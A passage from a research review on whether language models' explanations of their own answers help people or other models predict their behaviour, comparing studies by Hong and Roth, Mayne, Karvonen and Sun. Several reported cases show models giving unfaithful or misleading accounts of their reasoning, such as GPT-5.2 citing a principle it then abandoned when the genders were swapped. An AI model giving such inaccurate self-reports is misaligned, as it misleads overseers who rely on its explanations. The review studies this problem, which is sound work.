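Explanations helped most when they contained a criterion that GPT-4 also applied to the follow-up question. For example, one participant read in an explanation that the National School Lunch Program provides free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, concluded that few American students are guaranteed lunch at school, and used that to predict GPT-4's answer. In the first phase, participants making such predictions often relied on simple rules, such as expecting GPT-4 to repeat its first answer.

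Some follow-ups were so similar to the starter question that people could already predict the answer. One participant wrote that an explanation about the National Zoo in Washington, which has no harbour seals, only supported their earlier guess. Such ceiling effects probably limited the gains for word substitutions and changed quantifiers, where people were right about 80 percent of the time from the start. Ceiling effects can't explain the lack of improvement on the questions language models wrote, because people got about half of those wrong.

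Other explanations did not cover the condition that the follow-up changed. In one, GPT-4 wrote that a dealer could buy a Boeing 737-800 "if all conditions align", and the follow-up changed those conditions. The participant wrote that they weren't sure whether the "robot" would still think so. Hase and Bansal's students had the same difficulty with the "bittersweet" film review.

Persuasive details in an explanation sometimes led people to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. One explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant inferred that GPT-4 would judge police work to be dangerous. The inference was sensible, but the comparison did not determine GPT-4's answer to the follow-up question.

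Newer models also write misleading explanations. Mayne and colleagues found that about 6 to 9 percent of explanations from recent OpenAI, Anthropic and Google models led all five of their predictor models to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car continue straight ahead and kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women swapped places, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

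The four patterns are plausible, but Hong and Roth picked the examples to illustrate their numerical results and don't count how often each pattern occurred. In their guidelines, they also encouraged participants to quote the explanation and suggested reasons they could give, such as that similar conditions lead to the same answer and opposite conditions to the opposite answer. Some people may therefore have quoted the explanation to justify a prediction they would have made anyway.

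### Language models in place of the participants

Hong and Roth gave the same task to two language models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and the stronger GPT-4.1. Explanations raised the accuracy of GPT-3.5 Turbo by about 30 percentage points and that of GPT-4.1 by about 15, averaged over the explained models and types of follow-up. Explanations raised people's accuracy by 2 points.

Much of this difference arises because the language models could decline to make a prediction, which was scored as a wrong answer, while people always had to guess. The table shows results for GPT-4's chain-of-thought explanations, averaged over the seven kinds of follow-up.

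| Predictor model | Made a prediction (%) | Right when it made one (%) | Right overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, without explanation | 52 | 84.3 | 44 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with explanation | 85 | 85.5 | 74 |
| GPT-4.1, without explanation | 64 | 84.0 | 54 |
| GPT-4.1, with explanation | 81 | 85.8 | 70 |

Explanations mainly made the models predict more often. When they did predict, their accuracy rose by only 1 to 2 points. That understates the benefit, since the additional predictions were probably harder and the models still got most of them right. A fairer comparison with people would replace each refusal with a coin flip. By this estimate, the gain is about 13 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 7 for GPT-4.1. (These figures are approximate, partly because a few other rows in the published tables contain more correct predictions than predictions.)

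Even after this correction, the language models seem to have benefited more than people did, and on different questions. People gained most on the added-context questions, where both models gained least from these explanations. On the three sets written by language models, people gained nothing, while GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 30 to 33 points and GPT-4.1 gained 15 to 21 before the correction. Testing only the models would therefore have suggested that explanations are very useful on questions where they did not help people.

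Individual predictions did not match well either. Hong and Roth report that people and GPT-3.5 Turbo gave the same answer on average for 60 percent of questions without explanations and 59 percent with them. For GPT-4.1, the average was about 57 percent with or without explanations, so the stronger model was no better as a stand-in for people.

Agreement of 60 percent is low for yes/no answers. If people are right 63 percent of the time, a model is right 81 percent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 58 percent of questions, because both are right on 51 percent and both are wrong on 7 percent. The observed agreement is close to this, so there is little sign that the models tended to get the same questions wrong as people did. On presupposition flips with explanations, GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people only 30 percent of the time.

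Testing several language models doesn't solve this problem, because they may all differ from people in the same way. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026), three small language models predicted text classifiers' labels and agreed with each other about 85 percent of the time. Explanations had little effect on their predictions. On several datasets, a language model could predict more than 70 percent of a classifier's labels from only the task description and the label names, even though the classifier was wrong on half of the test items. Poché and colleagues suspect that the language models mostly solved the classification task themselves. They recommend including more of the classifier's errors and using tasks that a language model can't easily solve from what it already knows.

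How much explanations improve predictions also depends on which model makes the predictions. When Karvonen and colleagues trained models to explain their own behaviour, the resulting explanations helped weak predictor models but misled strong ones, because the explanations made confident, specific claims that were often wrong. A test with only one predictor model could therefore have made the training look like a success or a failure, depending on the model chosen. It is hard to know in advance which model, if any, would respond to explanations as people do.

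Mayne and colleagues cite Hong and Roth's study as a positive result alongside their own, in which explanations from 18 models raised readers' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 points. But all the readers in Mayne and colleagues' study were language models, so the human part of Hong and Roth's study provides little support for expecting the same gains in people. In a later paper, Hong and Roth call it an open question how closely language models' predictions match human understanding.

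*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a different use of simulated people. It compared 31 language models acting as users of an AI agent with 451 real users on the same 165 tasks. The simulated users were more cooperative than the real ones and often gave more favourable ratings. It recommends keeping simulations for fast, broad comparisons and testing any claims about real users on real people.

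Such a check for explanations should include enough people to detect an accuracy gain of a few percentage points. If nobody changed their general approach between phases and about 15 percent of predictions switched between right and wrong, detecting a true gain of 2 points with 80 percent power would take roughly 3,000 predictions in each phase. That is several times as many as Hong and Roth collected, but an online study with a few hundred participants could collect them.

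## Rationales and attributions compared with language models as the readers

None of the experiments with people described so far tested free-text rationales and feature attributions on the same counterfactual test inputs. Studies from 2026 compared more explanations on many more inputs by having language models make the predictions instead of people. Their rankings show which explanations help language models, and may not apply to people. In Hong and Roth's earlier study, such models' predictions agreed with people's only about 60 percent of the time. The prediction tests also don't measure whether anyone likes the explanations.

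### Six formats on the same questions

In their June 2026 comparison, Hong and Roth used 1,204 pairs of questions from SQuAD 2.0, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia passages. Each pair was about the same passage. The explained model answered the first question, and GPT-5-mini, the predictor model, predicted the explained model's answer to the second, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The explained model was supposed to reply "NA" to the questions that have no answer in the passage. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the explained model's answer exactly, apart from minor formatting.

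The models being explained were small versions of Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen2.5, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They generated their own chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations. The attributions came from MExGen, a method that alters parts of the passage and measures how the probability of the model's answer changes. It scores whole sentences first, then the words in the highest-scoring sentence. Hong and Roth put the highest-scoring sentence, the highest-scoring word or both into a fixed template. In another format, GPT-4o-mini turned the same evidence into a single fluent sentence.

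The table shows the simulatability gain in percentage points.

| Explanation | Llama | Mistral | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 24.0 | 18.4 | 22.3 |
| Attribution, top sentence | 16.9 | 9.9 | 14.7 |
| Attribution, top sentence and word | 8.9 | 8.1 | 8.8 |
| Post-hoc | 3.2 | 2.8 | 4.5 |
| Attribution, reworded by GPT-4o-mini | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.4 |
| Attribution, top word | −0.3 | −1.1 | 0.6 |

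The large differences aren't due to chance. Llama's chain-of-thought explanations turned 332 wrong predictions into right ones and 43 right ones into wrong ones, a gain of 24 points with a standard error of about 1.5. Word attributions also changed GPT-5-mini's predictions, but they corrected 58 and made 62 wrong.

Rationales ranked first or fourth, depending on whether the model wrote them before or after its answer. The reworded attributions lost most of the benefit of the template sentences, even though both came from the same evidence. Readers might well prefer the fluent reworded version, but nobody rated either one.

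### The predictor had to do without the passage

Hong and Roth write that the predictor model sees the original input, which would include the passage. But the prompts in their appendix contain only the two questions, the first answer and, in the second phase, the explanation. If these prompts are complete, GPT-5-mini was predicting answers about a passage it wasn't given, and an explanation could help just by supplying some of the passage's text.

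In one example, the second question was "When was the Office of Eastern Medicine founded?" Without an explanation, GPT-5-mini predicted 1890. It correctly predicted "NA" when given reasoning from Llama or one of the other two models, which included the fact that the passage mentions only an Office of Western Medicine, dating from 1263. A predictor that had read the passage would be unlikely to answer 1890.

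In another pair, the first question asks what the Islamic State proclaimed itself in 2015, although the passage dates the proclamation to 2014. The second asks what type of group it is. Even a perfect explanation of how a model handled the wrong date would not show how it would answer the second question. To predict that answer, the predictor needs the passage or its own knowledge. If it had been given the passage, it could often have answered the second question itself, so the baseline would have been higher and the gains probably much smaller.

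Missing text could also explain why rewording made the explanations so much less useful. For a question about who patented a steam engine in 1805, the top sentence names Arthur Woolf and adds that in 1804 he had invented a way to reduce heating and cooling. The reworded version keeps the patent but drops the earlier invention, and the word attribution is just "Arthur". Dropping the invention is reasonable for explaining the first answer, but if the next question is about 1804, only the full sentence helps.

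Hong and Roth tested whether randomly chosen sentences from the passage would help as much. For Llama, they raised accuracy by 4.5 points on average, compared with 16.9 for the sentence MExGen ranked highest. Hong and Roth conclude that the top sentence carries information specific to the attribution. That sentence may instead help because it contains the first answer, since people who write several questions about a passage probably return to the same informative sentences. A better control would use a simple text search to find the sentence containing the first answer. If that sentence helped as much as MExGen's, the attribution method would have added nothing.

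Passage text alone doesn't explain the differences in gain, however. The format with both a sentence and a word contains everything in the sentence format, yet its gain for Llama is only about half as large. Perhaps GPT-5-mini used the extra word in its prediction. The printed examples also do little to explain the gap between chain-of-thought and post-hoc explanations. In the Woolf example, both give the same fact about the patent, and the chain-of-thought version only adds that the year was not 1804.

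Chain-of-thought explanations again helped most when a second model, DeepSeek-R1, was the predictor, but the strong result for sentence attributions did not recur. With Llama as the explained model, the gain was 17.9 points for chain-of-thought, 3.9 for sentence attributions and 1.6 for post-hoc explanations. The lead of sentence attributions over post-hoc explanations fell from almost 14 points with the first predictor to about 2 with DeepSeek-R1. When both predictors saw the same sentence attributions, they made the same prediction only 29 percent of the time.

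Hong and Roth also trained small "student" models to imitate the explained models, with or without explanations in the training data. Only chain-of-thought explanations consistently improved the imitation. They are therefore the safest choice for the best type in this comparison, while the ranking of sentence attributions depends heavily on who or what reads them.

### Phrases against single words

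Longer highlights also beat single words in a comparison that appeared in a 2025 conference paper and then in Sun's 2026 thesis. Here readers could see the whole input, so the highlights did not supply any missing text.

The explained models were BERT and BART, two language models of about the same age. They predicted whether one sentence follows from another or whether evidence supports a claim. The comparison covers highlights of single words, pairs of words and pairs of phrases. Each pair takes one part from each of the two texts. For example, a pair of phrases might link "the most populous county in the USA" in a claim with "Los Angeles County" in the evidence.

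For each form of highlight, Sun trained an "agent", a new model of the same kind as the explained one, to reproduce the explained model's labels. Special symbols in the agent's input marked the highlighted words and their rank. Another agent learned from the same inputs without marks. Each form's score is the simulatability gain, measured in F1 instead of accuracy. Sun marked the same number of words for each form to keep the comparison fair.

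Across two models, two datasets and three attribution methods, pairs of phrases came first in 9 of 12 comparisons and improved the agents' F1 by up to 7.9 points. This supports Hase and Bansal's suspicion that single words are the wrong unit for explaining text models, at least for tasks that require comparing two texts.

The agents had an easier task than the predictors in Hong and Roth's study, because they saw highlights for the same input whose label they had to predict. Such highlights can leak the label, because the choice of words depends on the model's prediction and an agent can learn during training which choices go with which label. Jacovi and Goldberg's imaginary system, which highlights punctuation when the model is wrong, leaks information in this way. Sun argues that highlights cannot leak the label because they add no information to the input, but that argument leaves out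 how the words are chosen. Some of the 7.9 points may therefore come from the pattern of marks rather than from anything a person could use.

This comparison did not include rationales, and nobody rated the highlights. The closest thing to a human judgement is how well the highlights matched words that people had marked as important. Pairs of phrases matched those words better than single words did, but the model's prediction changed more often when Sun removed the top single words or word pairs than when Sun removed the top phrases.

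Because each form had different strengths, Sun proposes combining them but does not test this here. Two later chapters of the thesis do combine them, using highlights to guide a model as it writes rationales. In the chapter on fact-checking, the rationale explains why the model is uncertain, and the highlights are pairs of phrases that mark where the claim and the evidence agree or conflict. One version lists these phrases in the prompt, and another also steers the model's attention towards them. Both produced more faithful explanations than ordinary prompting, and people generally preferred them. The version with steering was more faithful, but people found the other more helpful. Neither chapter tests whether the combination helps a reader predict the model.

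### How much one model's reasoning reveals about another

If an explanation mostly supplies facts about the task, it should help a reader predict other models too. Hong and Roth tested this by giving GPT-5-mini one model's chain-of-thought explanation and asking it to predict a different model. Llama's explanations improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama by 24.0 points and its predictions of Mistral and Qwen by an average of 18.2 points.

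The reasoning is probably less specific to Llama than that comparison suggests, because Mistral and Qwen were also harder to predict from their own reasoning. Their own explanations gave gains of 18.4 and 22.3 points, or 20.3 on average. Llama's explanations therefore helped about 90 percent as much as these models' own. Hong and Roth likewise conclude that the gain comes mainly from information about the task and less from information about the particular model.

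Chain-of-thought explanations were the most useful type for predicting answers, but a reader who learned the passage's contents from another model's notes would have predicted the answers almost as well.

### A third of the wrong predictions

Mayne and colleagues asked the same question about newer models, using inputs that give the predictor all the facts. They took records from six datasets on topics such as heart disease, income and employees leaving their jobs, and turned each record into a short description. The explained model made a yes/no prediction about the person and explained it. The predictor model then predicted the explained model's answer for a similar record that differed in at most two attributes. A seventh dataset used dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should kill.

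For the six record datasets, the second input was another record from the same dataset. This avoids the impossible cases that automatically editing the first record can create, such as an executive with an entry-level salary. The study used 7,000 pairs in total, 18 explained models and five predictor models.

Their main measure is the normalized simulatability gain, which divides the gain in accuracy by the largest gain possible. For Qwen 3 32B, average accuracy rose from 71.18 to 81.44 percent. That is about 10.3 of a possible 28.8 points, a normalized gain of about 36 percent, so the explanations removed roughly a third of the wrong predictions.

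Normalized gain divides the increase in accuracy by the room for improvement, which can change how models rank. Explanations from Claude Haiku 4.5 raised predictors' accuracy by 7.5 points, and those from Claude Opus 4.5 raised it by 7.4. But predictors did better on Opus without explanations, so Opus has a slightly higher normalized gain, 28 percent compared with 27 percent for Haiku.

All 18 models had positive average gains, from 11 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B to 37 percent for Gemma 3 4B. Among the Qwen models, explanations from larger models were mostly better, but the proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed no such trend. The topic mattered more, with an average normalized gain of 43 percent for diabetes and only 6 percent for the car dilemmas. For Gemma 3 12B the gain on the dilemmas was −30 percent, so predictors did worse with its explanations than without them.

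With the Qwen 3 models, explanations written for the user were more useful than the raw reasoning, which averaged 722 words against 135 for the explanations. Hong and Roth found that chain-of-thought explanations beat post-hoc ones, but their chain-of-thought explanations averaged only 31 to 36 words because the researchers asked for concise steps. A long record of a model's reasoning may be harder to use than a summary, even if it contains everything a predictor needs.

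### A small advantage for self-explanations

Like Hong and Roth, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from another model. They used only explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer, so no replacement supported a different answer. The table shows the normalized gain in percent for the three strongest models in each family.

| Family of the explained model | Its own explanation | Another model's explanation | Difference |
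|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9 | 31.7 | 4.3 |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2 | 31.2 | 3.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9 | 30.2 | 2.7 |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2 | 28.0 | 2.3 |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0 | 33.2 | 1.7 |

(Some differences don't match the columns because of rounding.)

In every model family, models' own explanations helped more than another model's, and all the differences would be unlikely to arise by chance. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have information about their own decisions that an outside observer can't work out. But the advantage is small, roughly 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points of accuracy. Another model's explanations provided 88 to 95 percent of the gain.

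In one example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2's explanation stressed the employee's short time at the company, while Claude's cited low pay, a junior position, age and education. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and more years at the company. All five predictors got the explained model's answer right when given its own explanation and wrong when given the other model's.

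Models trained on similar texts may use similar criteria, for example that chest pain suggests heart disease, which could explain why another model's explanation usually worked so well. Explanations may also help just by making predictors less likely to expect the answer to change. When the explained model gave the same answer to both inputs, predictors without explanations wrongly predicted a change in 17 to 39 percent of cases, depending on the predictor. With explanations, this fell to between 12 and 20 percent.

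Mayne and colleagues describe this as explanations correcting a bias. But any text that argues firmly for the first answer might make a predictor more likely to repeat that answer, even if the text doesn't mention the model's criteria. They don't report a control with arguments that mention no criteria, which would show how much of the gain comes from this effect. Repetition alone can't explain the employee example, because both explanations argued for the same answer but led to different predictions.

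### When every predictor gets it wrong

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if all five predictor models make the wrong prediction after reading it. The rate of highly misleading explanations was about 15 percent for Qwen 3 0.6B and 13 percent for Gemma 3 1B, well above the 6 to 9 percent for larger models.

The label is somewhat harsh, because it can apply even when every predictor was also wrong without the explanation. Some of these cases may just have been hard to predict, and in others the explained model may have been inconsistent. When Mayne and colleagues asked Qwen 3 32B the same questions repeatedly, its answers varied so much that even a predictor who always predicted its most common answer would have reached a normalized gain of only 78 percent. No explanation of a single answer could have closed the remaining gap, although a good one might have mentioned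 the uncertainty.

For the proprietary models, explanations tended to help more when the model reported higher confidence. With Claude Opus 4.5, explanations raised accuracy by 16.8 points at high confidence, 8.9 at medium and 2.9 at low. The smaller open models showed no consistent pattern. Across all models, high confidence did not mean that the model's answer was more likely to be correct.

The gain also depends on the reader. Qwen 3 32B, the weakest of the five predictors without explanations, improved from 65.0 to 76.9 percent. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest, improved from 79.4 to 84.2 percent. Gemini had less room to improve, which explains some of the difference, but its normalized gain was also smaller, at about 23 percent compared with 34 percent for Qwen. Today's best models might gain even less, because they can already infer more from the input and the first answer. It is hard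 to say how much people would gain.

Mayne and colleagues also tested versions of the open model Olmo 3 saved at different stages of training. The normalized gain generally rose during the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. So this training doesn't seem to make explanations less informative, even though one stage teaches the model from preferences between responses, which might reward only plausibility. But the later training also included example answers and tasks with checkable solutions, so the improvement can't be credited to the preferences.

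### No gain when models behave unexpectedly

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result. They looked for surprising behaviour in a collection consisting mostly of real conversations with chatbots. An AI investigator then made different edits to the user's prompt and measured how often the behaviour still occurred in 30 responses to each version.

When Gemma 3 27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min), it gave the wrong range for the numbers the function returns in 26 of 30 responses. After the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30. The names "max" and "min" had apparently led Gemma to give a range that didn't match the arithmetic.

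A predictor model reads the conversation and predicts whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. An edit counts as having an effect if it changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as having no effect if the change was at most 15 points. The edits without an effect are not obviously irrelevant, because the investigator had considered each one promising enough to test.

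Karvonen and colleagues asked two models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-397B, to explain their own behavior. Five other models, ranging from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, then predicted that behavior with and without the explanations. Explanations from models without special training did not improve the predictions.

The choice of models to explain can't be the main reason Karvonen's result differs from Mayne's, because both studies include Qwen3-8B, which had a normalized gain of 29 percent in Mayne's. Strong predictors have less to gain, but even the weakest in Karvonen's test gained nothing, so predictor strength is not a good explanation either.

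Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks differ too much, which seems right. A record in Mayne's study lists 8 to 13 attributes, and the second record differs in at most two of them. An explanation that mentions the four or five most important attributes has a good chance of covering the change. In a long conversation, almost any word could matter, and an explanation may not mention the part the investigator edited.

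How the cases were selected probably matters too. Mayne's models explained every decision, including many obvious ones, whereas Karvonen's investigator selected strange-looking behaviour, where the usual reasons are most likely to be wrong. If Gemma had detected that the parameter names were misleading it, it would probably have given the right range in the first place.

Another of their cases shows how a sensible reason can mislead. With reasoning on, Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, and its reasoning mentioned that the show was a big hit. The show was also first on the list, and when the investigator moved it to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A reader who believed the reason would have predicted that the order made no difference.

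Mayne's data contain signs of the same limits. The normalized gain for Qwen 3 32B fell as the second record differed from the first in more attributes. In a small extra test with written questions about social stereotypes, the gain was 9 percent for Qwen 3 32B and 3 percent for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35 percent for each in the main study. So self-explanations seem to help most when the input is a short list of facts and the next input is nearly the same, which is rarely true of the questions people ask chatbots.

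### Training models to explain themselves

Karvonen and colleagues then trained both models on the investigator's findings. The models learned to write reports that listed the causes of a behaviour, the edits that supported each cause and the edits that made no difference. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones.

In a separate test that suggests what went wrong, Qwen3-8B judged who was at fault in personal disputes after the user had given an opinion. The trained model attributed its verdict to the user's opinion in 84 percent of cases where the opinion had changed the verdict, but also in 82 percent of cases where it had not. It had learned to name a likely cause without learning when that cause applied. The untrained model almost never mentioned the opinion.

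Such a report may help a weak predictor by suggesting causes it would have missed. A strong predictor can already identify likely causes from the conversation, so a detailed but wrong report mainly gives it reasons to abandon a good prediction. The detail might also impress people, although Karvonen and colleagues did not ask anyone to rate the reports.

Training worked better when the models did not have to write an explanation. Karvonen and colleagues showed the models a possible edit and trained them to answer yes or no when asked whether it would change their behaviour. On new conversations, both models became about as accurate as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations but had not been trained on these models.

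This success doesn't seem to depend on self-knowledge. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a similar Llama model on the same data about Qwen, Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. Swapping the two models gave the same result. Mayne's small advantage for self-explanations may still be real, because that test used written explanations and simpler decisions. But in both studies, another model could provide most or all of the information that the explained model could provide about itself.
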